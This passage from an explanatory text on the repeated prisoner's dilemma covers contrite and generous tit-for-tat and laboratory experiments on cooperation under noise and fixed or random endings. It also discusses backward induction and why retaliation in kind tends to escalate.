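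Contrite tit-for-tat is much better protected. It also makes Anna's threat from the section on deterrence credible. There she preferred not to carry it out because Ben would have retaliated in turn. A contrite Ben accepts her retaliation, so at δ = 0.9 she gets 32 points by retaliating and 30 by letting his offence pass. Ben gets 27 points if he accepts it at once, but 25.3 if he defects once more and accepts it a round later. A deliberate raid would bring him 29.3 points in total, slightly less than peace would. The modified tit-for-tat in Boyd's *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* was contrite in this way.

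Contrition depends on the two players agreeing about who offended first. If Anna mishears a civil remark of Ben's as an insult, she retaliates. Ben believes he did nothing wrong, so he retaliates too, and Anna sees this as a second offence. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the two then retaliate alternately, as tit-for-tat players would, because each believes the other started it and so neither is contrite.

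One side can sometimes explain who was responsible for an attack when the other side cannot tell from the attack itself. Axelrod quotes a British officer who faced a Saxon unit in the First World War, on a stretch of the front where both sides had been holding their fire. A salvo of shells landed while men from both sides were standing in the open. A German climbed onto his parapet and shouted that the Saxons were very sorry, that they hoped nobody was hurt, and that the Prussian artillery was to blame.

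Contrition also doesn't correct the other player's mistakes. If an ordinary tit-for-tat player defects by accident against a contrite one, the contrite player retaliates, the tit-for-tat player retaliates in turn, and they keep taking turns defecting until someone makes another mistake. A generous player would end the cycle by forgiving a defection, whether or not the original mistake was its own.

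Win-stay, lose-shift copes with errors of perception as well as action. If Anna mishears Ben, she defects once without cause, both defect in the following round, and then both cooperate again. But the rule does badly against a constant defector. Its player keeps switching between cooperating, for no points, and defecting, for 1 point, and so averages half a point a round. The defector averages 3, the same as when both players cooperate. A generous player with q = 1/3 averages about 0.67 against the same opponent, while tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats and contrite tit-for-tat players all end up with 1 point a round.

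Two win-stay, lose-shift players deter each other only if a raid and the round of mutual defection after it give the raider less than two rounds of peace would. This requires 2R > T + P and enough patience. With the standard payoffs, both sides equal 6. The raider receives 5 points first and 1 point later, so raiding beats peace at any δ below 1. If T were lowered to 4.5, the rule would deter raids between players with δ above 0.75.

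Boerlijst and colleagues also describe a variant they call Prudent Pavlov ("Pavlov" is another name for win-stay, lose-shift). The variant uses a simpler rule for standing, and players who follow it recover from errors of both action and perception.

### Getting out of mutual defection

A single act of restraint is enough to end alternating retaliation, because one of the two players is already about to cooperate in each round. Mutual defection is harder to end, because each tit-for-tat player waits for the other to cooperate first.

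At δ = 0.9, staying hostile is worth 10 points to each. A single peaceful move by Anna only leads to alternating retaliation, which, as the section on deterrence showed, is worth 23.7 points to her. If she cooperates a second time, although Ben was still defecting during her first peaceful move, her second one coincides with his first and both continue in peace. The two peaceful moves bring her

0 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.9² × 3 + … = 27 points.

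Anna gains 17 points by going first, but Ben gains 32, of which 5 come while she makes her first peaceful move and 27 come afterward. Each would prefer the other to go first, so Anna may hold back. If she plans to wait one round and then go first, she loses 1.7 points by waiting if Ben does nothing and gains 2 if he makes the first move. Waiting is better for her if she thinks the chance that he will move is above about 46%. Ben can reason the same way, so two people who both expect peace soon can prolong the fight.

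Anna also doesn't know whether Ben would respond to peaceful moves. If he always defects, two peaceful moves leave her with 8.1 points instead of 10. With these payoffs, the risk is small compared with the possible gain, so the attempt is worth making if there is at least a one-in-ten chance that he plays tit-for-tat. Now suppose that she loses 10 points each time she is exploited (S = −10). The attempt brings her 17 points if he responds and −10.9 if he doesn't, so she would need to be about 75% sure that he would respond. Someone who could lose a great deal from being exploited once may therefore stay hostile even when the enemy would probably respond.

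Some of the other rules end mutual defection without either player having to decide to cooperate first. Two win-stay, lose-shift players return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Two generous players with q = 1/3 take 4.2 rounds on average to reach mutual cooperation. But two tit-for-two-tats players who have both defected twice in a row keep defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would after mutual defection. Borufsen's tournament program, described by Knight and colleagues, had a special provision for mutual defection.

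In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for governments to end a hostile exchange, with the nuclear arms race in mind. He called it GRIT, short for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction". One side would announce a series of small concessions, invite the other side to reciprocate, and make each concession on schedule even if the other side did not respond at first. If the other side did respond, the next concession could be larger. The first side would keep enough weapons to retaliate and would answer any attack with a limited response.

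A small concession limits what Anna can lose if Ben exploits it, which keeps S close to P. By announcing it, she tells him that her peaceful move is deliberate and not just her turn to cooperate in a cycle of alternating retaliation. By promising a series of concessions, she commits herself to a second peaceful move. Without that move, she and Ben would only start taking turns retaliating. Because she can still retaliate, he has little to gain by taking the concessions and giving nothing back.

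The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested parts of the programme in the 1970s and 1980s. Volunteers played repeated games like the prisoner's dilemma against a partner whose moves the experimenters controlled. They generally cooperated more when the partner announced peaceful moves and then carried them out than when it silently followed tit-for-tat. This supports Osgood's idea that announcements and consistency build trust. However, volunteers who trusted the partner had little to lose, and the calculation above already favours going first in that case. The experiments are weaker evidence about an arms race, in which misplaced trust could be disastrous.

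### A tournament with mistakes

Generosity and contrition each have a weakness, and how much it matters depends on the other players. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the two using the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament, with a 1% chance that each intended move would be switched to its opposite. It tested four new rules against these programs: contrite tit-for-tat; win-stay, lose-shift; and generous versions of tit-for-tat and of win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperated 10% of the time when they would otherwise have defected.

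Generous tit-for-tat scored higher than all 63 original programs, and contrite tit-for-tat scored higher than all but five. Win-stay, lose-shift scored lower than 55 of the original programs, and its generous version lower than 48. Wu and Axelrod then varied the noise from 0.1% to 10%. Both forms of tit-for-tat did well throughout, but the generous form did slightly better at low levels and the contrite form did slightly better above 1%.

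They also ran a simulation in which successful rules became more common over 2,000 generations, starting with equal shares of all 67 rules. Harrington's program, which had come eighth in the original tournament, did well for a few hundred generations and then declined, much as it had without noise. Generous tit-for-tat rose early and then faded. Contrite tit-for-tat led by generation 1,000 and made up 97% of the population at the end. The two versions of win-stay, lose-shift had each fallen below one in a million of the population by generation 100.

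Wu and Axelrod explain that the leader changed because programs that could not correct their own mistakes gradually disappeared. Most of the original programs were of this kind, so at first it helped a player to forgive others' mistakes as well as correct its own. The surviving programs could correct their own mistakes, so a contrite player had little need to forgive and was harder to exploit than a generous one.

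These results are strong evidence that contrition works when all players can see every move actually made. The tournament's only noise was errors of action, and Wu and Axelrod did not test the errors of perception that defeat contrite players. The tournament was also a hard test for win-stay, lose-shift, because it used the standard payoffs, under which constant defection scores well against that rule.

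In a simulation Nowak and Sigmund published in 1992, generous tit-for-tat did best. Patrick Grim cites it in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996) as showing that strict tit-for-tat does not win in the end when players make random errors. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1993 simulation, the most successful rule was win-stay, lose-shift. That simulation included only rules that react to the previous round, whereas the tournament programs were far more varied.

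Payoffs also mattered in the simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues, which began with a population of unconditional defectors and let new rules appear at random, with a 0.1% rate of errors of action. In the first set of 100 runs, T was 5.5, which is too high for win-stay, lose-shift to deter raids. Contrite tit-for-tat or rules close to it took over in 79 runs. Rules from a family called Remorse won the other 21. These rules cooperate only after mutual cooperation or when they themselves are in bad standing.

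In the second set, with T at 3.5, contrite tit-for-tat and similar rules won 71 runs, and win-stay, lose-shift and its relatives won 20. The remaining nine populations settled on a rule under which players cooperated only when in bad standing. They swung between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and averaged 2 points a round.

Contrite tit-for-tat had an advantage at the start of these runs. It can invade a population of defectors as easily as tit-for-tat can, because it gives a defector only one free round. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift do poorly among defectors and can spread only after some other rule has displaced the defectors.

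### How people play when mistakes happen

Van Lange and colleagues found that noise reduced people's cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner, and that a more generous partner could limit this effect. The researchers controlled the partner's behaviour in that experiment, but other experiments have let people choose their own rules.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas by computer. After each round, the match had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so matches averaged about eight rounds. Players never had the same partner for more than one match. In the main sessions, each intended move had a 1/8 chance of turning into its opposite. The computer told players when this happened to their own move but not when it happened to their partner's.

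A player who cooperated lost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. When the benefit was 3, the only equilibrium was for everyone to always defect, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. At the higher benefits, which allow cooperative equilibria, they cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds.

Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency, which means not retaliating against a first defection, from forgiveness, which means trying to cooperate again after retaliating. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, and tit-for-two-tats is both. A version of grim trigger that tolerates defections for a couple of rounds is lenient but not forgiving.

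The researchers ran further sessions with the highest benefit and lower error rates to see how noise affected the two. They also estimated which rules people were using by finding the mix of candidate rules that best fitted the moves in each person's last four matches.

| With a benefit of 8 | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
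| Cooperated after partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after retaliating | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Estimated share using lenient rules | 40% | 82% | 63% |
| Estimated share using forgiving rules | 53% | 78% | 57% |

People were much more lenient when a defection might have been an accident. In a questionnaire afterwards, many said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. But they were somewhat more lenient at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8, which surprised the researchers.

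Fudenberg and colleagues then calculated what a player using each rule would earn in an average match against the mix of rules people were using. The next table gives their results for the lowest and highest benefits, at an error rate of 1/8. "Patient grim trigger" means defecting permanently only after three consecutive rounds in which at least one player defected.

| Rule | Share, benefit 3 | Units a match | Share, benefit 8 | Units a match |
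|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 29% | 3.7 | 23% | 21.0 |
| **Grim trigger** | 14% | 3.0 | 4% | 24.0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 19% | 2.4 | 7% | 29.0 |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | 5% | 1.5 | 20% | 29.7 |
| **Patient grim trigger** | 6% | 1.8 | 11% | 29.2 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 0% | 0.7 | 0% | 25.4 |

When cooperation brought little benefit, the most hostile rule earned the most and restraint reduced earnings. When cooperation brought a large benefit, tit-for-two-tats earned more than any other rule that people used, but it beat tit-for-tat by only about 2%, and at a benefit of 5 the two were practically equal. One likely reason for the small difference is that most tit-for-tat players had lenient partners, who ended the retaliation for both of them. Both rules earned much more than those that led to permanent defection, either after a single incident or from the start.

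Nobody appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift, even at the highest benefit, where it would have been an equilibrium for both players to follow it. The researchers had suspected that people would find it odd to cooperate straight after mutual defection, as the rule requires. Avoiding the rule also made sense, because the rule would have earned less than most of those people did use.

The success of tit-for-two-tats depended on other people not exploiting it. When both players use it, either could gain by defecting every other round, so it is not an equilibrium at any of the four benefit levels, but almost nobody defected this way. At the two highest levels, defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any rule in use, but people did not do this either. The gain at the highest level would have been only 0.2%, which would have been hard to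 discover in about eleven matches.

Constant defection is harder to explain, because it earned almost a third less than tit-for-two-tats at the highest benefit. In those sessions, 16% of the players defected in more than 85% of their rounds. They had hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that most partners would have cooperated in return. Meeting someone who cooperated in the first round did not make them more likely to cooperate in the next match.

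Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that players were lenient mostly for strategic reasons. At the end of each session, people could give money to a stranger, and those who gave more had not been more lenient in the games, so the lenient players do not seem to have been unusually kind. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment for a 2016 project on the reliability of laboratory economics, and an entry in FORRT's replication database, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, records the attempt as successful.

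## Interactions with a known end, an uncertain end or none

In the experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another, so players never knew that a round was their last with a partner. Many real dealings end on a date both sides know, such as the end of a lease or job. According to a well-known argument, the threat of retaliation cannot keep the peace in such cases, even at the start.

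### The argument from the last round

Suppose that Anna and Ben will play exactly eight rounds with the standard payoffs. Nobody can retaliate after round eight, so both will defect in that round, because defecting scores more whatever the other does. They will defect in round eight however they behave in round seven, so fear of retaliation gives neither a reason to cooperate in round seven. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to round six and so on back to round one. Anna and Ben end up with 8 points each, when steady cooperation would have given them 24 each.

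The argument needs stronger premises with each step back:

- For round eight, both players must know that it is the last round, and each must want as many points as possible.
- For round seven, each must also know that the other will reason this way in round eight.
- For round six, each must know that the other knows this. A match of 200 rounds needs almost 200 layers of such knowledge.
- These beliefs must also survive surprises. If Ben cooperates in round one, Anna has seen him do something that the argument rules out, but she must still be certain that he will defect later.

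Critics have attacked the assumption about surprises. *Backward-Induction Arguments* defends the argument as it applies to ideally rational players by reading its premises as covering what they would believe in situations that never arise. It stresses that little follows for ordinary, imperfect players.

Real players mostly accept the step about the last round, but they aren't certain that the other side will defect. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) had 302 people play a series of matches with changing partners. Some played matches of exactly eight rounds, and the others played matches that had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. From the fifth match on, players also stated in every round how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate, and accurate answers could earn them money.

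By the end of the sessions, slightly more than 80% of players in each version cooperated in round one. In round eight, cooperation was below 20% with the fixed ending but stayed high with the random one. After seven straight rounds of mutual cooperation, players with a fixed ending still put the chance that their partner would cooperate in round eight at just under 60% on average, compared with over 95% when the match might continue.

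Given that doubt, cooperating early makes sense. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, the best plan for eight rounds is to cooperate seven times and defect in the last round, which scores 26 points, compared with 12 for defecting throughout. Knowing the backward induction argument may not change what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions informal experiments that Howard Raiffa ran around 1950, in which neither "tutored" nor "untutored" players behaved as the argument predicts.

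Uncertainty about the length can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible in equilibrium with only a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. (A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

### A small chance of facing tit-for-tat

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out how much doubt about the other player can matter. Suppose that Anna and Ben both know how many rounds they will play. Ben thinks Anna probably wants as many points as possible, but he sees a 10% chance that she can only play tit-for-tat.

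With n rounds left, Ben could cooperate until Anna first defects and then defect for the rest of the match. If she plays tit-for-tat, he gets 3 points a round instead of the 1 point from mutual defection. If she doesn't, she can exploit him once, which costs him 1 point. Compared with mutual defection throughout, he gains on average at least

0.1 × 2n − 0.9 × 1

points. This is positive if at least five rounds are left, and with 100 rounds left it is about 19 points.

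Suppose that Anna is not a tit-for-tat player. As long as she copies Ben's moves, he can't rule out that she is one. Once she defects after he has cooperated, he knows she isn't, and backward induction then applies to the remaining rounds. Defecting would gain her 2 points immediately but lose her 2 points in every later round in which they would have cooperated. She therefore imitates tit-for-tat until the end is near, and Ben does well to cooperate with her whichever kind of player she is.

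Kreps and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects. The limit depends on the payoffs and on Ben's doubt, but not on the length of the match. With the standard payoffs and a 10% doubt, defection can occur only in the last 63 rounds in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. In a match of 1,000 rounds, Anna and Ben would cooperate for at least the first 937. With a 1% doubt, defection could begin about 600 rounds before the end. These limits are loose. In one example, where the partner is certain to play tit-for-tat, their formula gives a limit of ten rounds, although defection should occur only in the last round.

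Cooperation can survive even if Ben knows that Anna is not a tit-for-tat player, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She keeps imitating one in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he profits too. Other kinds of doubt support cooperation less reliably. If each player suspects that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, they can cooperate until near the end, but permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

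Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this model directly and found that it predicted people's behaviour well.

### When no round is known to be the last

Backward induction has no known last round to start from if every round has the same chance δ of leading to another. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is also the value of one point a round. That is two rounds at δ = 0.5, four at δ = 0.75 and ten at δ = 0.9. Actual lengths vary widely. At δ = 0.9, one match in ten stops after a single round and about a third last more than ten rounds.

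In a fixed ten-round match, players who reach round nine have one round left. If each round instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another (δ = 0.9), players in round nine can still expect an average of nine more, as they could in round one, so their reasons for restraint do not weaken as the match goes on.

If δ instead measures patience, the players' incentives are the same, but the interaction may never end, so a feud between patient players can go on for ever.

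### Random and fixed endings compared

People might cooperate more when δ is high simply because they expect more rounds. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó tested this by comparing matches that ended at random with fixed-length matches that had the same expected number of rounds. The players were 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the match would continue, and the chance of continuing was zero, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, matches lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. The table shows the share of players who cooperated in each round, leaving out the first three matches, when players were still learning.

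| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One round only (two groups)** | 9%, 10% | | | |
| **Two rounds, fixed** | 13% | 7% | | |
| **Two rounds expected, random** | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| **Four rounds, fixed** | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| **Four rounds expected, random** | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

In the last round of a fixed match, people cooperated about as rarely as strangers who met only once. They also cooperated less in round one than people in matches with a random ending, which suggests that they were already taking the known end into account. Overestimating the length of random matches can't explain the gap, because 93% of the people Dal Bó asked in an additional experiment estimated that length correctly or too low.

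Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs that differed only slightly. At δ = 1/2, mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium under one set but not the other. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds when it could be an equilibrium and 3% when it could not.

A later survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 studies. The effect of δ turned out to depend heavily on experience. For payoffs equivalent to T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, their estimates of cooperation in round one are:

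| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First match** | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| **Seventh match** | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| **Fifteenth match** | 20% | 50% | 81% |

New players respond only weakly to the chance of meeting the same partner again. They learn to respond more strongly, partly from how long their earlier matches happen to last. Players were six percentage points more likely to cooperate with their next partner after a match that lasted 15 rounds than after one that lasted five.

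Players often defect even when a cooperative equilibrium exists. In the seventh match, 49% of players cooperated in round one where there was such an equilibrium, compared with 14% where there was none, and some groups with one hardly cooperated at all. The confidence a player needed in the other side was a better predictor. Dal Bó and Fréchette calculate this threshold as the probability of facing a grim-trigger player at which playing grim trigger and always defecting earn the same. With the standard payoffs, it is 1/2 at δ = 0.6 and only 1/17 at δ = 0.9. Cooperation was common only where the threshold was low. A large loss from being exploited raises the threshold, and groups facing such a loss cooperated less, even when δ was high.

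Some comparisons of endings gave different results from Dal Bó's. The survey describes an experiment in which random endings did not raise contributions to a common fund, although contributions fell more sharply as a known end approached. Another study found no difference between endings in the prisoner's dilemma, but each person played only one match and so had no chance to learn.

### How cooperation unravels with experience

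If people learn to respond to δ, they might also learn backward induction. Earlier experiments had conflicting results. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed data from five of them and ran a new experiment with students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 matches of a fixed length with randomly drawn partners. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. In the "easy" version, T was 63 and S was 22, and in the "difficult" version, T was 87 and S was 5.

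The second column below shows the same measure of confidence for matches of fixed length. The other columns show the share who cooperated in matches 1–15 and in matches 16–30.

| Version | Confidence needed | Round one | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficult, 4 rounds** | 100% | 29%, then 20% | 4%, then 3% |
| **Difficult, 8 rounds** | 41% | 49%, then 57% | 8%, then 4% |
| **Easy, 4 rounds** | 41% | 49%, then 45% | 10%, then 4% |
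| **Easy, 8 rounds** | 19% | 80%, then 88% | 9%, then 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating would require the same confidence in the other player in the difficult eight-round version as in the easy four-round version. Cooperation in round one did not differ significantly between the two, even though backward induction takes twice as many steps in the longer match. Long matches therefore seem to encourage cooperation because players have more rounds in which to benefit from it, not because they fail to follow a longer chain of reasoning.

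With practice, players settled on what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates up to a chosen round and then defects for the rest of the match, or starts defecting earlier if the other player does. In the easy eight-round version, 57% of play fitted a threshold strategy in the first match and 89% in the last. The best reply to someone who plans to start defecting in round seven is to start in round six. Among pairs who got past round one without a defection, the most common round for the first defection became about one round earlier with every ten matches.

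The earlier studies disagreed because players learned both to defect sooner at the end of a match and to stop defecting haphazardly at the beginning. In Andreoni and Miller's ten-round matches, for example, cooperation in round one rose from 36% in the first match to 86% in the last.

Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player's choices and used it to simulate many more matches. In the easy eight-round version, players still cooperated in the early rounds after 1,000 matches, though less and less. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. Removing the most cooperative players from the simulation sped up the decline only a little, so the mechanism described by Kreps and colleagues is probably not the main reason the decline is slow.

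Mistaken beliefs probably matter more. After six rounds of mutual cooperation in fixed-length matches, Aoyagi and colleagues' players overestimated the chance of cooperation in round seven by 13 percentage points. For about 80% of players, the best reply to their beliefs was to cooperate for longer than was best against their actual partners. Nachbar's *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989) found a similar pattern in evolutionary simulations of fixed-length games, where cooperation could flourish for long periods before it eventually died out.

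These students went through thirty relationships of the same kind in an hour and a half, which few people do outside the laboratory. Most people may therefore never get past the slow early stage of unravelling.

### What a long future makes possible, and what it costs

A long future helps tit-for-tat players deter each other, but it also gives a feud more time to run. The next table uses the standard payoffs. Its last two columns show how many points the two players together can expect to lose, compared with peace, if a feud lasts for the whole interaction.

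| δ | Expected rounds | Does tit-for-tat deter a single raid? | Loss from alternating retaliation | Loss from mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | No | 2 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 4 | Yes | 4 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 10 | Yes | 10 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 100 | Yes | 100 | 400 |

Tit-for-tat already deters a raid at δ = 0.75. Raising δ to 0.99 multiplies the points lost in a feud by 25, while the raid that might start it still gains only 2 points. The longer future also lets players forgive more offences without inviting new ones. But strict tit-for-tat players forgive none, so a mistake exposes them to the whole loss.

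The loss grows in this way only if nobody ends the feud. Two contrite tit-for-tat players lose 1 point each from an accidental defection whether they have ten rounds left or a thousand. A way of making peace is therefore worth far more to people who expect to deal with each other for years than to people who will soon part.

A near end limits the damage a fight can do. With three rounds left, even constant mutual defection lowers each player's score by only 6 points. But players also have less reason to avoid a fight or settle one. A contrite player who has offended accepts a retaliatory defection to restore cooperation in the following rounds. If the retaliation would come in the last round, no rounds remain in which to cooperate, and the offender does better to defect again.

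### The parting shot

The victim of a hostile act in the last round has no chance to retaliate. With the standard payoffs, defecting in that round earns 2 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 point more if the other player defects. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's first tournament, but two programs apparently used late defections to outscore it by 5 points in their matches against it.

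When people in an experiment know which round is the last, most of them defect in it. In the later matches run by Embrey and colleagues, only 3% or 4% of players cooperated in the last round. But if both sides see the end coming, they usually defect at the same time, and each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

A person has an advantage if only they know that the end is near. Suppose that Ben has secretly arranged to move house, while Anna expects to go on seeing him. She has no reason to defect first, so he can count on her cooperation until his last day. When the ending is random and neither knows when it will come, neither can save a defection for the last round. If the chance of another round is always 90% (δ = 0.9), a hostile act has only a one-in-ten chance of going unanswered.

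A parting shot is also less safe if the two may meet again. The chance of a later meeting then takes the place of δ. If Anna will remember the offence and Ben would want to be on good terms with her, a two-in-three chance of meeting again is enough to deter him. Dal Bó ruled this out by never pairing the same two people twice. He also arranged the pairings so that a player's choices could not influence anyone that player would meet later. The low cooperation in his final rounds therefore shows what people do when a parting shot is completely safe, which it seldom is among neighbours or colleagues.

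Reputation can make up for the victim's inability to retaliate. If Ben's next partner hears what he did and defects against him once in response, he loses 3 points, more than the 2 he gained. This deters him only if the news travels and he still has partners to come. When everyone knows who the last partner will be, backward induction undermines reputation too, as in the chain-store example in *Reputation and Repeated Games*. Kreps and colleagues first developed their method for that puzzle. If competitors think there is even a small chance that the store enjoys fighting, a store that doesn't still has a reason to fight the early competitors, because giving in would show later ones that it is safe to enter.

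## Why retaliation in kind tends to escalate

In the games so far, every hostile act is the same size, so a player who answers one defection with another returns exactly what they received, and both players know it. Real insults, blows and sanctions vary in size, and the two sides may measure them differently. Ben may think he made a mild joke, while Anna feels humiliated. If both try to retaliate equally but disagree about what is equal, their quarrel can grow even though neither wants it to.

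### When harm grows and when it dies out

Suppose Anna always returns k₁ times the harm she receives, and Ben always returns k₂ times. If Ben starts by doing harm h, Anna answers with k₁h, Ben with k₁k₂h, Anna with k₁²k₂h, and so on. Each pair of retaliations multiplies the harm by k₁k₂, so from one round to the next it grows if k₁k₂ is above 1, stays the same if it equals 1, and dies out if it is below 1.

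The table starts with 10 units of harm from Ben. Each cell gives Ben's act and then Anna's reply.

| Round | k₁ = 1.4, k₂ = 1.0 | k₁ = 1.4, k₂ = 1.4 | k₁ = 1.4, k₂ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 14 | 10, 14 | 10, 14 |
| 2 | 14, 19.6 | 19.6, 27.4 | 8.4, 11.8 |
| 3 | 19.6, 27.4 | 38.4, 53.8 | 7.1, 9.9 |
| 4 | 27.4, 38.4 | 75.3, 105.4 | 5.9, 8.3 |
| 5 | 38.4, 53.8 | 147.6, 206.6 | 5.0, 7.0 |

In the first case, Ben returns exactly what he gets, yet the harm roughly doubles every two rounds. Anna may not realise that she is the one raising it. Suppose she feels Ben's blows at full strength but underestimates her own, so that 14 units from her seem like 10. When Ben's first blow is 10 units, she returns 14 and believes she has matched him. He then returns 14, which looks to her like an escalation. Ben gave 10 and got 14, so he thinks she escalated. Each can sincerely accuse the other even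 though only Anna's perception is biased.

To stop the growth, Ben would have to return less than 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what he receives. Even then the quarrel can do a lot of damage before it fades. When k₁k₂ is below 1, the total harm is

h(1 + k₁)/(1 − k₁k₂),

which in the last column comes to 150 units, or 15 times the harm of Ben's first act.

Forgiveness can have the same effect as weaker retaliation. If each player lets an offence pass with probability q, as generous tit-for-tat players do, the expected harm changes by a factor of (1 − q)²k₁k₂ over a round. With q = 1/3, the expected harm shrinks even if both players return 1.4 times what they receive. The random mistakes discussed earlier could start a quarrel or end one, but a bias in measuring harm shifts retaliation in the same direction every time.

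### Pressing back with equal force

In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues measured what happens when people try to return exactly what they received. Six pairs of volunteers each rested their left index fingers in moulded supports, under force sensors attached to motors. A motor first pressed on one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds at a time. The researchers told each person to match the force they had just felt, and neither knew what the other had been told.

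The force rose by an average of 38% a turn. After eight turns it had risen by 3.2 newtons, to about fourteen times the motor's starting force, and the increase was statistically significant within every pair. In the model, k₁ and k₂ were both about 1.38, so the force nearly doubled each time both members of a pair had pressed.

The researchers then tested twelve other people one at a time. The motor pressed on each person's left finger, and they tried to reproduce the force by pressing on the same finger with their right hand. They consistently pressed too hard. When they used a joystick to make the motor press instead, they were much more accurate. Shergill and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts what a person's own movement will feel like and subtracts part of the sensation, so a force feels about half as strong when people produce it themselves.

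This second test differs slightly from the situation of the pairs, who never felt the force on the finger they were pressing and had to judge it from their own moving finger. Earlier studies had found that sensation is also weaker in a moving finger, so the explanation is plausible for the pairs, although the experiment did not test it on them directly.

### Taking and giving

People may also reciprocate harm and kindness to different degrees. In *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take*, Keysar and colleagues (2008) ran five experiments with the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. The recipients then got a chance to respond. They answered giving with about as much generosity as they had received, but responded more selfishly to taking, even when both produced the same division of the money.

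Retaliation in kind tends to escalate partly because the same outcome seems less generous when it results from taking. According to Scientific American's *How Conflicts Escalate*, people judged someone who gave them $50 out of $100 to be more generous than someone who took $30 of their $100, which would have left them with $70. Keysar told Medical Xpress, in *The more you take the more you lose* (2008), that taking "escalates". *An Experimental Study of Asymmetric Reciprocity* cites Theo Offerman's similar 2002 finding that people lowered someone's payoff in response to bad intentions more readily than they raised it in response to good ones.

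These findings imply that if people return favours about equally but respond to slights with worse ones, friendly exchanges stay level while unfriendly ones escalate. How strongly people reciprocate may also vary between cultures. *Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity* (Deng, Wang et al., 2021) used three experiments to compare how people in East Asian and North American settings reciprocate good and bad treatment over time.

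A dictator game gives people unusual freedom. People who respond selfishly gain money, so what looks like harsher retaliation may partly be an excuse to keep more.

### Seeing malice in an ambiguous act

Anna's reply to Ben also depends on why she thinks he acted as he did. In *Trolling is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Velez, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed people staged footage from an online video game, featuring an act whose motive was unclear. They varied three cues: whether the game's rules rewarded the act, whom it targeted, and whether such behaviour was normal in that community. The cues affected whether people saw the act as trolling, meaning deliberately trying to upset other players.

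In *Many video game trolls are actually just vigilantes acting on a misunderstanding*, Dolan (2026) describes a study of 290 American adults who regularly played video games. Participants watched a three-minute video in which a player made their character dance over the body of another character who had just been defeated, then rated how malicious this was on a seven-point scale.

| Cue | Less suspicious version | More suspicious version |
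|---|---|---|
| **Reward for dancing** | Ten points: 4.03 | No points: 4.69 |
| **Target of the dance** | Opponent: 4.12 | Teammate: 4.60 |
| **Reputation of the community** | Polite: 4.08 | Toxic: 4.63 |

The effects of the cues added up. Based on these averages, the same dance would get an estimated rating of about 3.5 when all three cues pointed to innocence and 5.2 when all three pointed to malice.

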